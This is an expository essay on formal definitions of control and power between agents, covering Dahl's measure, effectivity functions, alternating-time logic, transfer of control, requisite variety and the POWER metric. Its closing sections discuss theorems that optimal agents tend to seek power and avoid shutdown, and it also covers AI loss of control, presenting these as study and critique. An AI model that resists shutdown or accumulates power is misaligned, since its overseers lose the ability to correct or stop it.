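# Defining and measuring control between agents

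## What a definition of control between agents has to settle

Political scientists, philosophers, game theorists and, more recently, AI researchers have tried to define control between agents. An agent here is anything that chooses among actions in pursuit of goals, such as a person, a firm, a state or a computer program. When several agents act in the same situation, one can ask how much each of them determines the outcome. Researchers have not agreed on how to answer this. They use "control", "power", "influence" and "dominance" for overlapping concepts, and a measure that suits one of these often gives odd results for another.

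An example from the political scientist Robert Dahl's *The Concept of Power* (1957) shows how the disagreement arises. Whenever the president of an imaginary company announces a new policy, the top officials comply immediately, but the head of sales proposed every one of these policies to the president first. The president could be said to run the company, since the officials act on his word, but so could the head of sales, since his ideas become policy. Dahl's example favors the head of sales, because he uses it to show that whoever holds power has to act before the others respond. But suppose the head of sales has learned to propose only what the president already wants to hear. Then the president is in charge, even though the order of events is the same. Or suppose the officials would resign over any policy they disliked, and both men know it. Then the officials determine, without saying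 anything, which policies are announced.

Different answers to the question of who controls whom can each be partly right. To give a single answer, a definition has to specify who the agents are (is "management" one agent or several?), what each of them can do (may the president refuse a proposal?), and which differences between outcomes count. It also has to specify which goals to consider. A president may get the policy he wants this year even though he couldn't have gotten any other, so he can appear to have control if we consider only his actual goal, but not if we consider all the goals he might have had.

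Finally, a definition has to state what the other agents are assumed to do. Of all the items, this one causes the most trouble when an author leaves it open. If the officials might do anything, the president cannot get a policy carried out, because they might all refuse. If they are assumed to act as they actually do, which is to obey, he can get almost any policy carried out. If they are assumed to look after their own interests, the answer depends on whether obeying benefits them. The president can therefore have no control, nearly full control or something in between, depending on the assumption, even though the facts about the company are the same.

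### Power to, power over, and power that nobody uses

Much of the philosophical dispute concerns the difference between power *to*, the ability to bring outcomes about, and power *over*, the ability to change what another agent does or gets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) lists Thomas Hobbes under power *to*, since he defines power as a person's present means to some future good. It lists Max Weber under power *over*, since he defines power as the probability that someone can carry out his own will despite resistance. Philosophers disagree about whether power *over* is a kind of power *to*. Amy Allen and, in his later work, Steven Lukes say that it is, because imposing one's will on others is one ability among many. Hanna Pitkin and Thomas Wartenberg think the two concepts differ fundamentally and that nobody should try to build a single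 account of both.

Reducing "power over" to "power to" looks fairly harmless for measurement. If the outcomes include what B does and gets, then A's power over B is A's power to bring about outcomes of that sort. This does not imply an asymmetry, since A may have a great deal of power over B while B has just as much over A. Anyone who wants "power over" to mean that A stands above B has to add that as a separate condition.

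A second distinction, independent of the first, is between having power and exercising it. Lukes argued in 1974 that the study of power should stay with power over people, and later defined power as a potential that may never be realised. *A mathematical theory of power* (De Luca, 2024) defines potential power as A's ability to make promises or threats, and actual power as the resulting change in B's behaviour or welfare. The two often go together, but neither guarantees the other. Exercised power leaves traces in a record of what happened, whereas identifying an unused ability requires working out what would have happened otherwise.

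### Dahl's definition

Dahl says that A has power over B to the extent that A "can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do". In one of his examples, a person standing on a street corner "commands" all drivers to keep to the right, and they do. In another, a policeman at an intersection orders traffic that would have gone straight ahead to turn, and it turns. Only the policeman has power over the drivers, because they would have kept to the right without being told.

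The formal version compares two probabilities. Let *p*₁ be the probability that B does *x* if A does *w*, and *p*₂ the probability that B does *x* if A does not do *w*. The amount of A's power, for that response and by that means, is

*M* = *p*₁ − *p*₂.

Dahl's example is a student called Jones, who has about one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request does not change that chance, so *M* is 0. A threat to fail him in the course raises it to 99 in a hundred, so *M* is 0.98. Besides this difference in probability, Dahl requires that A's act come before B's response and that the two be connected in some way. He also insists that the statement "A has power over B" is barely informative until one names A's resources, how A uses them, the range of B's responses at issue and the size of the change.

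*M* can be negative. If a father's request to mow the lawn always sends his son off swimming, when the boy would otherwise have stayed at home, the father has a large effect but doesn't get the lawn mown. As Dahl points out, the formula does not depend on what A intends. He uses *influence* and *control* interchangeably, but this section separates them. A has *influence* if A's behaviour changes what B does or what happens, in any direction. A has *control* if the change is reliably in the direction A wants. *Dominance* is a narrower relation between two agents whose goals conflict, in which one of them regularly prevails.

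The words "not otherwise" also hide a choice of *baseline*, the alternative against which one measures an effect. *M* compares A's act with A's not performing it. Other definitions, which De Luca sets side by side, make different comparisons. Randall Bartlett compares B's decisions and welfare with what they would have been had A not existed or not acted. Pranab Bardhan asks whether A can alter the game so that B ends up with a different result. Consider a night guard who sleeps through his shift while burglars keep away because they believe he is awake. His sleeping changes nothing compared with his staying awake, but his effect may be large compared with there being no guard. Two people who agree on every fact can therefore report different amounts of power because they picked different baselines. Samuel Bowles adds direction. His sufficient condition for A to have power over B is that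 A can use sanctions to move B's actions in ways that serve A, while B cannot do the same to A. If two neighbours can each punish the other, both pass Bardhan's test, but neither meets Bowles's condition.

Dahl doubted that any of this would yield a single scale. He could get ten students to sit an examination on a Friday afternoon with near certainty. The New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the parking limit. He thought there was no answer to whether he or the police had more power, because we have no rule for weighing the kind of response, the number of people and the change in probability against one another. We can rank agents on one of the three only when they match on the other two.

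Dahl ran into a worse difficulty when he turned to data. With James March and Nasatir, he had ranked 34 United States senators by how much more often the Senate passed a measure when a given senator voted for it than when he voted against it. The voting record does not show what senators did before the vote, so the three treated each vote as a sign of the senator's earlier efforts. But a senator who took no position, guessed the majority perfectly and voted with it would top the ranking, even though he was following the Senate and influencing nobody. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon. His definition survives it, because it compares what happens when a senator acts with what happens when he does nothing, and the chameleon does nothing before the vote. Applying the definition, however, requires observations of what senators do before they vote, which Dahl thought would seldom exist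 even for a body as visible as the Senate.

### Getting what one wants without controlling it

Dahl's definition begins with an effect on someone else, whereas Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) begin with the agent's own aims in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They object that much of the writing about humanity losing control to AI never defines control. They define it as the ability to set "plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve those goals reliably, where a goal is a desired state of the world or a set of such states.

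Both qualifications exclude cases in which someone gets what they want without controlling anything. Humanity doesn't control the sunrise, however much it wants one, because the sun will rise whatever anyone does. A lottery winner doesn't control the result, because nobody can win reliably without cheating. Chin and colleagues treat being in control as an active state, in which someone must act and must not succeed by chance alone.

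*Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) recounts how the political theorist Brian Barry drew a similar distinction using probabilities. Barry defined luck as how likely a person is to get the result they want without trying, and decisiveness as how much trying adds to that likelihood. Someone who wants the sun to rise has luck but no decisiveness, because it will rise whatever they do. Someone who wants to win a lottery has no chance without a ticket, so they have no luck, and buying a ticket gives them a little decisiveness. Power is the range of unfavourable preferences among other people against which a person remains decisive. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, that makes Mexico luckier than Costa Rica but not more powerful. Keith Dowding turned this into a test that holds the world fixed, varies only what the other agents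 want, and examines how likely A is to get its way by acting.

Dowding concluded that capitalists are often "systematically lucky". Electoral pressures keep governments from moving to a socialist economy, so owners of capital get what they want without acting, and whether they also have power depends on whether they could respond to a challenge. Lukes and Haglund object that politicians feel those pressures because their prospects depend on what capitalists do in the ordinary course of business, and that a recurring match between interests and outcomes is not plausibly chance. They also argue that powerful groups shape what others believe their interests to be. I think this last objection is more serious, because Dowding's test varies other people's preferences as though A had not influenced them.

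The dispute exposes a weak point in the newer definition. Chin and colleagues count any goal that inaction would reliably achieve as a foregone conclusion. If a ruler's ministers guess his wishes and fulfil them before he speaks, the definition, taken literally, implies that he controls none of what they do for him, which seems wrong. Dowding's test handles this case better because it checks whether the ruler would still get his way if the ministers wanted something else.

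Chin and colleagues also reject the terms "control-er" and "control-ee". They argue that these terms hide how goals are set and what means are used to reach them, and presuppose an asymmetry that may not exist. They speak instead of an entity, which sets goals, and a system, which the entity uses to achieve them, and the two may overlap. For example, a delivery company uses its drivers to deliver parcels on time, while each driver sets goals about the route and uses a truck to reach them. The company and the driver can both be in control, at different levels. It also follows that people can lose control because AI systems disrupt their affairs, without any AI system gaining it. tsvibt (2022), in a blog post on how minds steer the world, likewise denies that control is a fixed quantity, giving the example of two people who throw rocks at the same window at the same moment and both break it.

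The definition sets no threshold for "plausible" or "reliable" and leaves both to the context and to whoever sets the goal, so an agent that asks for little can be as fully in control as one that asks for a lot. It also treats other agents mainly as part of the environment. Other agents' reactions are the whole difficulty in the XYZ Corporation case, but Chin and colleagues acknowledge only that such reactions may occur and leave the game-theoretic extension to further work.

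### Whether one number could be enough

John Wentworth (2024), in *Three Notions of "Power"*, separates dominance from bargaining power and from the ability to get what one wants. Zhu Di, emperor of China from 1402 to 1424, had dominance but did not get good terms from it. Foreign envoys made shows of submission to him, and he sent them home with gifts often worth more than their own. Kevin Systrom had bargaining power but few people to command when he sold Instagram, which had 13 employees, to Facebook for a billion dollars. In 1774, the year smallpox killed the king of France, Benjamin Jesty, an English farmer with neither rank nor riches, protected his wife and children from the disease by deliberately giving them cowpox.

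The kinds of power Wentworth distinguishes differ in how they can be measured. Animals often back down before one another in a consistent order, so it makes sense to rank them by dominance. Bargaining power can be roughly measured in money when there are enough traders and enough things to trade. The ability to get what one wants has no such common unit; for example, knowing how to prevent smallpox does not help anyone prove a theorem. Tarsney (2025) uses decision theory in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* to reach a compatible conclusion, that one cannot always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about the agent's goals. Anyone who wants to put a number on this kind of control therefore has to say which goals count and how much weight each one gets.

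### Games, and one small game in particular

Game theory offers a way to write such choices down. A *game form* lists the agents, the actions open to each and the outcome of every combination of actions, but not what the agents want. A game is a game form together with *payoffs*, numbers that represent how much each agent values each outcome. The agents' abilities depend only on the game form, but what they will do also depends on the payoffs. A *strategy* is a rule that specifies what one agent does in every situation where it might have to act, including situations that never arise.

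A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which in De Luca's version has two players who each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each loses 1. If both defect, each loses 5. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other loses 6. Whatever the other player does, a player loses 1 less by defecting, so the only equilibrium is for both to defect. Both would be better off if both cooperated, but neither can bring that about alone.

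The definitions of control give different results in an even smaller case, the *handover game*. Agent A moves first and can either fix outcome *a*, which ends the game, or hand the decision to agent B, who then picks *b* or *c*. Both agents know the rules and the payoffs.

| Outcome | How it comes about | Payoff to A | Payoff to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | A fixes it | 1 | 0 |
| *b* | A hands over, B picks *b* | 2 | 1 |
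| *c* | A hands over, B picks *c* | 0 | 2 |

We work backwards from B's choice. If A hands over, B picks *c*, which is worth 2 to B, over *b*, which is worth 1. A foresees this and fixes *a*, which gives A 1, because handing over would leave A with 0. B's strategy, "pick *c* if A hands over", is never used, but it is still part of the equilibrium because it is why A does not hand over. Both agents would prefer *b* to *a*. B could promise to pick *b*, but the rules would not hold B to that promise once A had handed over.

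It is unclear whether A is in control. A settles the outcome alone, and B gets the worst of the three outcomes for it. But A misses its own favourite outcome because of the preference of B, which never moves. Suppose B's payoffs from *b* and *c* were swapped. B would then pick *b*, so A would hand over the choice and get 2 instead of 1. A's actions and the game form would be the same as before. In Barry's terms, A would be luckier but no more powerful, yet a definition based only on A's payoff would count the change as more control.

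## Which outcomes an agent can force

Swapping B's payoffs in the handover game made A better off without changing what A could do. We can avoid counting B's wishes as A's control by leaving out the payoffs and recording only what each agent can guarantee. A *goal* is any set of outcomes that an agent might want the actual outcome to be in. An agent *secures*, or *forces*, a goal if it has a strategy that brings the goal about whatever the other agents do.

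Game theorists call the full list of goals that each agent or coalition can force an *effectivity function*. Moulin and Peleg used it in 1982 to study voting in committees, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017). In the form that *Beyond Ability* (2026) gives, a coalition *C*, which may be a single agent, can force the goal *X* if

∃ *s* ∀ *t*: *o*(*s*, *t*) ∈ *X*.

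A coalition *C* can force a set of outcomes *X* if its members have a joint strategy *s* such that the outcome *o*(*s*, *t*) lies in *X* whatever strategies *t* the other agents choose. The coalition can therefore rule out every outcome outside *X*.

The handover game has three outcomes, so it has eight possible goals. Nobody can bring about the empty set, and the set of all three outcomes is certain to come about, which leaves six goals to check.

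| Goal | Can A force it? | Can B force it? |
|---|---|---|
| {*a*} | Yes, by fixing *a* | No |
| {*b*} | No | No |
| {*c*} | No | No |
| {*a*, *b*} | Yes, by fixing *a* | Yes, by planning to pick *b* |
| {*a*, *c*} | Yes, by fixing *a* | Yes, by planning to pick *c* |
| {*b*, *c*} | Yes, by handing over | No |

A can force four of the six goals and B can force two, even though B never moves when both agents follow their interests. Neither can force *b* alone, but they can together if A hands over, which leaves *b* and *c*, and B then rules out *c*. In general, if two coalitions with no member in common can each force a goal, together they can force an outcome that lies in both goals. One agent cannot force a goal while another forces its opposite. In the handover game, B can also force the opposite of every goal that A cannot force, which is why four and two add up to six. The same is true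 of any finite game in which two agents take turns and see each other's moves.

The count of four goals for A against two for B doesn't measure power by itself, because it depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. Suppose we split *c* into *c*₁ and *c*₂, according to whether B announces its choice by letter or by telephone. There are now 14 goals, of which A can force eight and B six. The ratio has fallen from 2:1 to 4:3, although neither agent has gained an ability that matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that no level of description is right or wrong in itself, so we need some rule for weighting goals before we can use a count to compare agents.

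The entry's example is the Council of the European Economic Community under the Treaty of Rome. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. Proposals from the Commission needed 12 of the 17 votes. No country could force anything alone, but the three largest could together force any decision. Luxembourg's vote never mattered for these proposals, because the other countries all had even numbers of votes and so could never have exactly 11 between them. Other acts needed 12 votes from at least four states, so Luxembourg could matter as the fourth. The entry treats every coalition with fewer than 12 votes as unable to rule anything out, which looks like a mistake. France and Germany could force a proposal's rejection by both voting against it, because the other four countries had only nine votes.

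### Committing first and answering later

A hallway lamp has two switches, one for A and one for B, and is on when they are in the same position. If A and B each set their switch once, at the same moment, A cannot guarantee that the lamp will be on, because B's switch may be in the other position. But for each position of B's switch, there is a position of A's that turns the lamp on. To force an outcome, an agent needs one strategy *s* that produces it for every strategy *t* the others might use (∃ *s* ∀ *t*). A weaker condition is that for every *t* there is some *s* that produces the outcome (∀ *t* ∃ *s*). Game theorists call these conditions *alpha-effectivity* and *beta-effectivity*, respectively.

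Having a reply to each of B's possible actions helps A only if A learns what B has done before acting. If A can see B's switch first, A alone decides whether the lamp is on, although the switches and the wiring are unchanged. In the handover game, B sees A's move before acting, so a strategy for B already includes a reply to each move. The goals B can force are therefore the same as those for which it has a reply to every move A could make.

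When people talk about control, they often mean a third, still weaker ability. An agent can *attain* a goal if it can bring the goal about given what the others are actually going to do. In the hallway, A can always attain light because one of its two positions would work, but A may have no way of knowing which.

### Forcing a result over many steps

Longer interactions can be drawn as a graph of states, in which each state specifies who moves and where the moves lead. To find every state from which A can force the play to reach a target, we work backwards:

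1. Start with a set that contains only the target.
2. Add each state where A moves and at least one move leads into the set.
3. Add each state where another agent moves and all of its moves lead into the set.
4. Repeat until a round adds nothing.

The final set is a *fixed point*, since applying the rule again leaves it unchanged. Here is a graph with six states, including the target T.

| State | Who moves | Possible next states | Round in which it joins the set |
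|---|---|---|---|
| T | nobody | none | start |
| 1 | A | T, 4 | 1 |
| 2 | B | T, 1 | 2 |
| 3 | A | 2, 4 | 3 |
| 4 | B | T, 5 | never |
| 5 | A | 4, 5 | never |

State 1 joins the set first because A can move from it to T. State 2 joins next, since both of B's moves now lead into the set, and state 3 follows because A can move to state 2. At state 4, B can always move to state 5, where A can only wait or return to state 4, so B can prevent A from ever reaching T.

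*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) extends this procedure to agents that move at the same moment. A state then joins the set if A has one action that leads into the set whatever the others do. The paper also distinguishes what an agent can force from what it could reach with everyone's help ("collaborative possibility"). In our graph, A and B could reach T together from all six states, but A can force it only from T itself and states 1, 2 and 3. Engineers had met the same distinction in a computer's memory protocol. They had checked that a given processor could read and write a memory cell if all the processors cooperated, but they wanted to know whether it could get access whatever the other processors did.

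Running the procedure for B shows that B can force T from every state except 5. So from states 1, 2 and 3, each agent can make sure that the play reaches T, and neither can prevent it. It would be odd to say that either agent controls whether the play reaches T.

An agent's goal can also be to stay within a set of acceptable states. To find the states from which A can force this, we start with the whole set and repeatedly delete those from which A cannot be sure of staying among the states that remain. If A wants to avoid T, we first delete states 2 and 4, because B can move from them to T. We then delete 1 and 3, because all of A's moves from them lead to T or to deleted states. Only state 5 remains. Engineers face this problem when they design a controller to keep a machine within its safe states.

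### Stating and checking claims about ability

Logicians have developed formal languages for such claims so that computer programs can check them. In *coalition logic*, which Marc Pauly introduced in 2001, the formula [*C*]φ means that coalition *C* can force the statement φ to be true in one step. *Alternating-time temporal logic* (ATL) adds time. In ATL, ⟨⟨*C*⟩⟩ followed by "eventually φ" means that *C* has a strategy that makes φ true at some point, whatever the others do. The operators "next", "always" and "until" work the same way. The richer ATL* allows any combination of these operators, so it can also express that *C* can make φ true infinitely often.

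Alur and colleagues show that, with full information, the time needed to check an ATL claim grows in proportion to the number of transitions in the graph multiplied by the length of the formula. For ATL*, the time grows doubly exponentially in the worst case, roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ.

People usually describe a system by its variables rather than writing down the whole graph, and 30 on-off variables already give more than a billion states. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) compares how hard it is to check explicit graphs and compact descriptions. Even with full information, checking an ATL claim about a compactly described system can take exponential time.

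Partial information makes it harder to determine which outcomes an agent can force. For each possible code of a keypad safe, some action opens the safe, but a person who does not know the code cannot tell the corresponding states apart and has to do the same thing in all of them. Logicians call a strategy that respects this limit *uniform*. Working backwards state by state no longer suffices, because the right move in one state may be wrong in another that looks the same. The usual method, which *I Would If I Could* (2026) describes, is to guess a whole uniform strategy, delete the transitions it would never use, and check that the claim holds on every remaining path. Checking one guess is easy, but an agent with two actions and 20 distinguishable observations has about a million strategies even if it remembers nothing.

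| What the agent sees and remembers | Cost of checking ATL when the model lists every state | Cost when the model is a compact description |
|---|---|---|
| Sees everything | Proportional to the size of the model | Exponential time |
| Sees part of the state, remembers nothing | Polynomial time with the help of a solver for NP problems, whose solutions are short and quick to check | Polynomial time with the help of a solver for problems whose solutions may be exponentially long |
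| Sees part of the state, remembers the past | No general method exists | No general method exists |

These results have been hard to get right. He et al. correct an earlier classification of compact models with partial information, and an erratum to the survey *Model Checking Logics of Strategic Ability* withdraws two of its theorems.

He and colleagues also distinguish two meanings of "can" that matter for the safe. On the objective reading, a strategy only has to succeed from the actual state. If the code is 4711, the person can open the safe, because "type 4711" is a uniform strategy that works. On the subjective reading, the same strategy has to succeed from every state the person considers possible, so someone who doesn't know the code can't open the safe. I think the subjective reading is closer to what we mean by control, since the objective one includes abilities people could use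 only by luck.

### Control as ownership

In ATL, the graph specifies what agents can do, but not where those abilities come from. Van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2005) proposed one source. They describe the world by true-or-false variables, each belonging to exactly one agent, who alone can set it. *Reasoning about the Transfer of Control* (van der Hoek, Walther and Wooldridge, 2010) adopts this model and gives an example with four agents and eight variables. Agent 1 owns *p* and *q*, and agent 2 owns *r*. Together they can make *p* and *r* true and *q* false, but agent 1 cannot set *r*.

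On this account, an agent *controls* a statement if it can make the statement true and can also make it false. So nobody controls a tautology such as "*p* or not *p*", because nobody can make it false, though one could say that everybody can make it true. Chin and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring that a goal not be a foregone conclusion. All the agents together control every statement about the variables that is neither a tautology nor a contradiction.

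In the handover game, A controls whether the outcome is *a* by the same two-sided test, since it can force both {*a*} and {*b*, *c*}. Neither agent controls whether the outcome is *b*, because both can prevent it but neither can ensure it. The same holds for *c*. B's two goals therefore amount to vetoes over *b* and *c*, which A also has.

The ownership definition, though, holds the other agents' variables at their current values. It therefore describes what an agent can attain, and two agents can control the same statement at once. In the hallway each agent owns one switch and can turn the lamp on or off while the other's switch stays put. Both control the lamp by this definition, although neither can force it to be on if they set their switches at the same time. Van der Hoek and colleagues write ◇ for "can make true" and □ for "remains true whatever these agents do", and nesting the two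 symbols distinguishes forcing an outcome from being able to attain it once the other agent's choice is fixed. ◇_A □_B φ requires a single choice by A that makes φ true whatever B chooses, whereas □_B ◇_A φ allows A's choice to depend on B's.

Their main addition is that agents can give variables away. If agent *i* hands *p* to agent *j*, the value of *p* stays the same, but from then on only *j* can change it. *First-order control* is the ability to set the values of variables, and *second-order control* is the ability to determine what others control by handing variables to them. Agent *i* cannot make *j* the owner of *p* by setting variables to true or false, however many it owns, but it can do so by transferring *p* if it owns *p*.

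In one example from van der Hoek and colleagues, a server and two clients control the variables *p*₁ and *p*₂. The server's goal is that the two are never true together, and the clients' goal is that at least one is true. At any time, the server owns one variable and a client owns the other. The server can guarantee its goal by setting its variable to false, and the clients can guarantee theirs by setting their variable to true. The agents may then swap variables, with the server passing *p*₁ to client 1 and taking *p*₂ from client 2, or the reverse. Van der Hoek and colleagues show that both sides keep their guarantees after any number of swaps, even though the variable each side owns keeps changing.

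Their general definition of control with transfers has the agent give variables away first and then set the ones it still owns. Oddly, this means that an agent that owns *p*, which is currently true, doesn't count as able to bring about "*p* is false and *j* owns *p*", even though in practice it could set *p* to false and then give it to *j*.

The basic model also lets anyone who may set a variable give it away. Van der Hoek and colleagues note that organisations often do not work like this, since we may let someone decide on our behalf without letting them pass the decision on. They therefore sketch a version with two separate lists, one for who may set each variable and one for who may reassign it. Whoever holds the right to reassign a variable can then take it back and give it to someone else. In the handover game, A cannot take control back. Once A has handed over, it can do nothing more,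 and B can force either *b* or *c*. Checking a claim in the basic model takes about as much computation with transfers as without them. In both cases the memory required grows only polynomially, though the time may be exponential.

### How many responses a regulator needs

Control often means keeping something steady, as a thermostat does with room temperature. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby asked how many different responses this takes. A disturbance occurs, a regulator detects it and responds, and the disturbance and response together determine the outcome. Here is a case with four disturbances and two responses.

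| Disturbance | Outcome after response 1 | Outcome after response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *w* | *x* |
| 2 | *x* | *w* |
| 3 | *y* | *z* |
| 4 | *z* | *y* |

The regulator can limit the outcome to two possibilities, for instance *w* and *y*, by using response 1 against disturbances 1 and 3 and response 2 against disturbances 2 and 4. It cannot limit the outcome to one, because all four outcomes in each column differ, and each response therefore produces a given outcome for only one disturbance. With two responses, the regulator can produce the same outcome for at most two disturbances, so four disturbances lead to at least 4/2 = 2 outcomes. If the regulator had to respond before seeing the disturbance, it could not rule out any of the four outcomes.

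Ashby called the general result the *law of requisite variety*. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* states it as

*V*(*E*) ≥ *V*(*D*) − *V*(*R*) − *K*,

where *V* is variety, measured here as the logarithm of the number of possibilities, *E* stands for the outcomes that matter, *D* for the disturbances and *R* for the regulator's responses. *K* is the variety that passive buffers remove, as a thick wall evens out the weather before the thermostat has to do anything. In the table, with logarithms to base 2 and no buffer, the law gives *V*(*E*) ≥ 2 − 1 = 1, that is, two outcomes. Ashby (1958), in *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems*, linked the law to Claude Shannon's theorem on how much noise a correction channel can remove.

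Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, objects that the law of requisite variety is a "limited tautology" rather than a law of nature, and that designers who treat it as a law may miss other options. I think he is right about its status. The bound follows by counting once we assume that the same response to different disturbances always gives different outcomes. Real systems may not satisfy this assumption. One umbrella, for example, keeps a person dry under countless patterns of raindrops. Having enough responses also doesn't guarantee control, because they may be the wrong ones. Chin and colleagues make requisite variety one of their four conditions for being in control, so they also consider how often a system can intervene and whether its decision-making uses the capacity it has.

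### What a guarantee leaves out

An agent can force an outcome only if it can guarantee that outcome even when the other agents act against their own interests. Forcing therefore doesn't depend on luck, but it also excludes anything A can only rely on B to do. If B prefers *b* to *c*, A can leave the choice to B and expect *b*, but A still cannot force it.

The *core* is one standard way to bring preferences back. An outcome is in the core if no coalition can force a goal whose outcomes its members all prefer to it. In the original handover game, *a* is not in the core because A and B can together force *b*, which both prefer. Outcome *c* is not in the core either, because A alone can force *a*, which A prefers. Only *b* is in the core, whereas reasoning backwards from B's choice gave *a*. The core assumes that A and B can hold each other to a joint plan, which they cannot do in the handover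 game. Adding preferences therefore also requires an assumption about which agreements the agents can keep.

The other weakness of guarantees is that they don't reflect how likely an agent is to succeed. Suppose A's attempt to fix *a* fails one time in a hundred, in which case the choice passes to B. A can then no longer force {*a*}, {*a*, *b*} or {*a*, *c*}, since after a failure B might pick an outcome outside the goal. This leaves A able to force only one goal, {*b*, *c*}, instead of four, while B can still force both of its goals, even though A still gets *a* 99 times out of 100 when it tries.

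Probabilities repair this. For each goal *X* we take the highest probability of reaching *X* that the agent can guarantee against every strategy *t* of the others:

*v*(*X*) = max over *s* of min over *t* of P(outcome in *X*).

A now has a value of 0.99 for {*a*}, {*a*, *b*} and {*a*, *c*}, 1 for {*b*, *c*}, and 0 for {*b*} and {*c*}. B has a value of 1 for {*a*, *b*} and {*a*, *c*} and at most 0.01 for everything else. If a goal counts as secured at a value of 0.95 or more, A again secures four goals and B secures two. In the hallway, A can guarantee a probability of one half that the lamp is on by tossing a coin to set its switch, provided that B cannot see how the coin lands. A person who can keep tossing a coin until it lands heads will succeed with probability 1. Under strict forcing, this would not count as an ability, because an endless run of tails is logically possible.

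The threshold is arbitrary, and small chances of failure accumulate. A plan that needs a hundred independent steps, each with a 99% chance of success, works only about 37% of the time. An agent may therefore meet the threshold for each step but not for the whole plan. Using the probabilities themselves avoids the sudden jump at a threshold, but still requires knowing them.

Other extensions deal with goals that an agent can meet more or less well. *Modal Extensions of Łukasiewicz Logic for Modeling Coalitional Power* (2014) replaces the yes-or-no goal with degrees on a finite scale, which measure how fully an outcome meets the goal, not how likely the outcome is. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (2026) studies whether a coalition has a single strategy that both forces a result over time and keeps its long-run average payoff above a threshold. For example, a courier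 may have one strategy that guarantees every parcel arrives and another that guarantees low fuel costs, but no strategy that guarantees both.

These refinements all keep the assumption that the other agents might do anything, so the president in Dahl's company can still attain his policies but cannot secure them.

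## How wide a range of goals an agent can reach

It seems wrong to say that the president has no control over policies that he can attain but not secure. We can measure this kind of control by averaging over the policies he might have wanted, instead of considering only the one he wants this year. An agent has *mastery* of a situation if it can achieve whichever of a wide range of goals it adopts there. Mastery comes in degrees, and researchers have proposed several formulas for it.

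### POWER for a single agent

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and write their measure of it in capitals, as POWER. Their agent moves among a finite number of states. In each state it picks an action, which determines the next state or the probabilities of the possible next states. A *reward function* *R* gives every state a number and stands for a goal. The POWER of an agent in state *s* is

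POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[*V*(*s*, *R*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

*V*(*s*, *R*, γ) is the largest total reward that an agent with reward function *R* can expect to collect from *s* onwards. A reward *t* steps ahead counts at γ*ᵗ* times its size, where γ lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 for a patient agent. We subtract *R*(*s*) because the agent gets that reward just for being in *s*. The weights on the later steps, γ + γ² + …, add up to γ/(1 − γ), so the factor in front turns the total into an average reward per step. Without this factor, the total would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1. E is the average over a distribution of reward functions, and whoever applies the formula has to choose that distribution.

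Suppose we draw each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can go to either of two states and stay there has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. With *n* such states, POWER is *n*/(*n* + 1), so a tenth state adds less than 0.01. POWER also depends on how often the agent can visit a state. If an agent can stay in its present state but can visit the other only every second step, its POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which falls from 2/3 for a very impatient agent (γ near 0) to 7/12 for a very patient one (γ near 1).

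A patient agent's POWER hardly changes when it makes a move it can undo. Turner and colleagues show that if an agent can go from either of two states to the other in one step, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ on this scale of rewards. Closing a door therefore hardly lowers a patient agent's POWER if it can open the door again, but locking the door and losing the key may lower it more.

### What the theorems prove

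The title of the paper refers to theorems about which actions are best for most reward functions. If A makes both choices in the handover game, it can either fix *a* or go on and pick *b* or *c*. There are six ways to assign the rewards 3, 2 and 1 to the three outcomes. Going on is best in four of them, and fixing *a* is best in the other two.

We can get this result without listing all six assignments. Swapping the rewards of *a* and *b* turns every assignment in which fixing *a* is best into one in which going on is best, so fixing *a* cannot be best in more than half of them. Going on is best more often because it is also best in the remaining assignments, where *c* has the highest reward.

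Turner and colleagues generalise this argument. A policy determines how often the agent visits each state. Suppose that swapping the labels of certain states turns every pattern of visits available from *s*′ into one available from *s*. Then, for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements give *s* more POWER than *s*′ as give it less. Under further conditions on which states the agent can reach by other routes, the same holds for which of two actions is optimal. Shutdown is usually a single state that the agent cannot leave, while staying active leads to many states, so avoiding shutdown is optimal for most rearrangements, at least for agents that maximise their long-run average reward. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it optimal not to die immediately, though few of them resemble the game's score.

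These theorems concern optimal policies in finite environments. Turner and colleagues point out that learned policies are rarely optimal and that in most real tasks the agent can't observe the full state, though they expect their main conclusions to carry over. A later chapter of Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies. The theorems also count every rearrangement of a reward function once, while designers may be far likelier to choose some than others, so "most" doesn't mean "probably". Turner and colleagues also construct an environment in which seeking POWER is suboptimal for most reward functions. This can happen because POWER is an average, so a minority of goals that gain a lot can outweigh a majority that lose a little.

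The theorems cover only a single agent, which is their biggest gap as an account of control between agents. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but acknowledge that they do not yet understand when seeking POWER disempowers them.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects to predicting an agent's behaviour from what it would do if its values were rearranged among states. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less will shut itself down. Most rearrangements of its values would make it avoid shutdown, but it acts on the values it has. The rearrangements matter only if its training could easily have produced them, which the theorems do not show.

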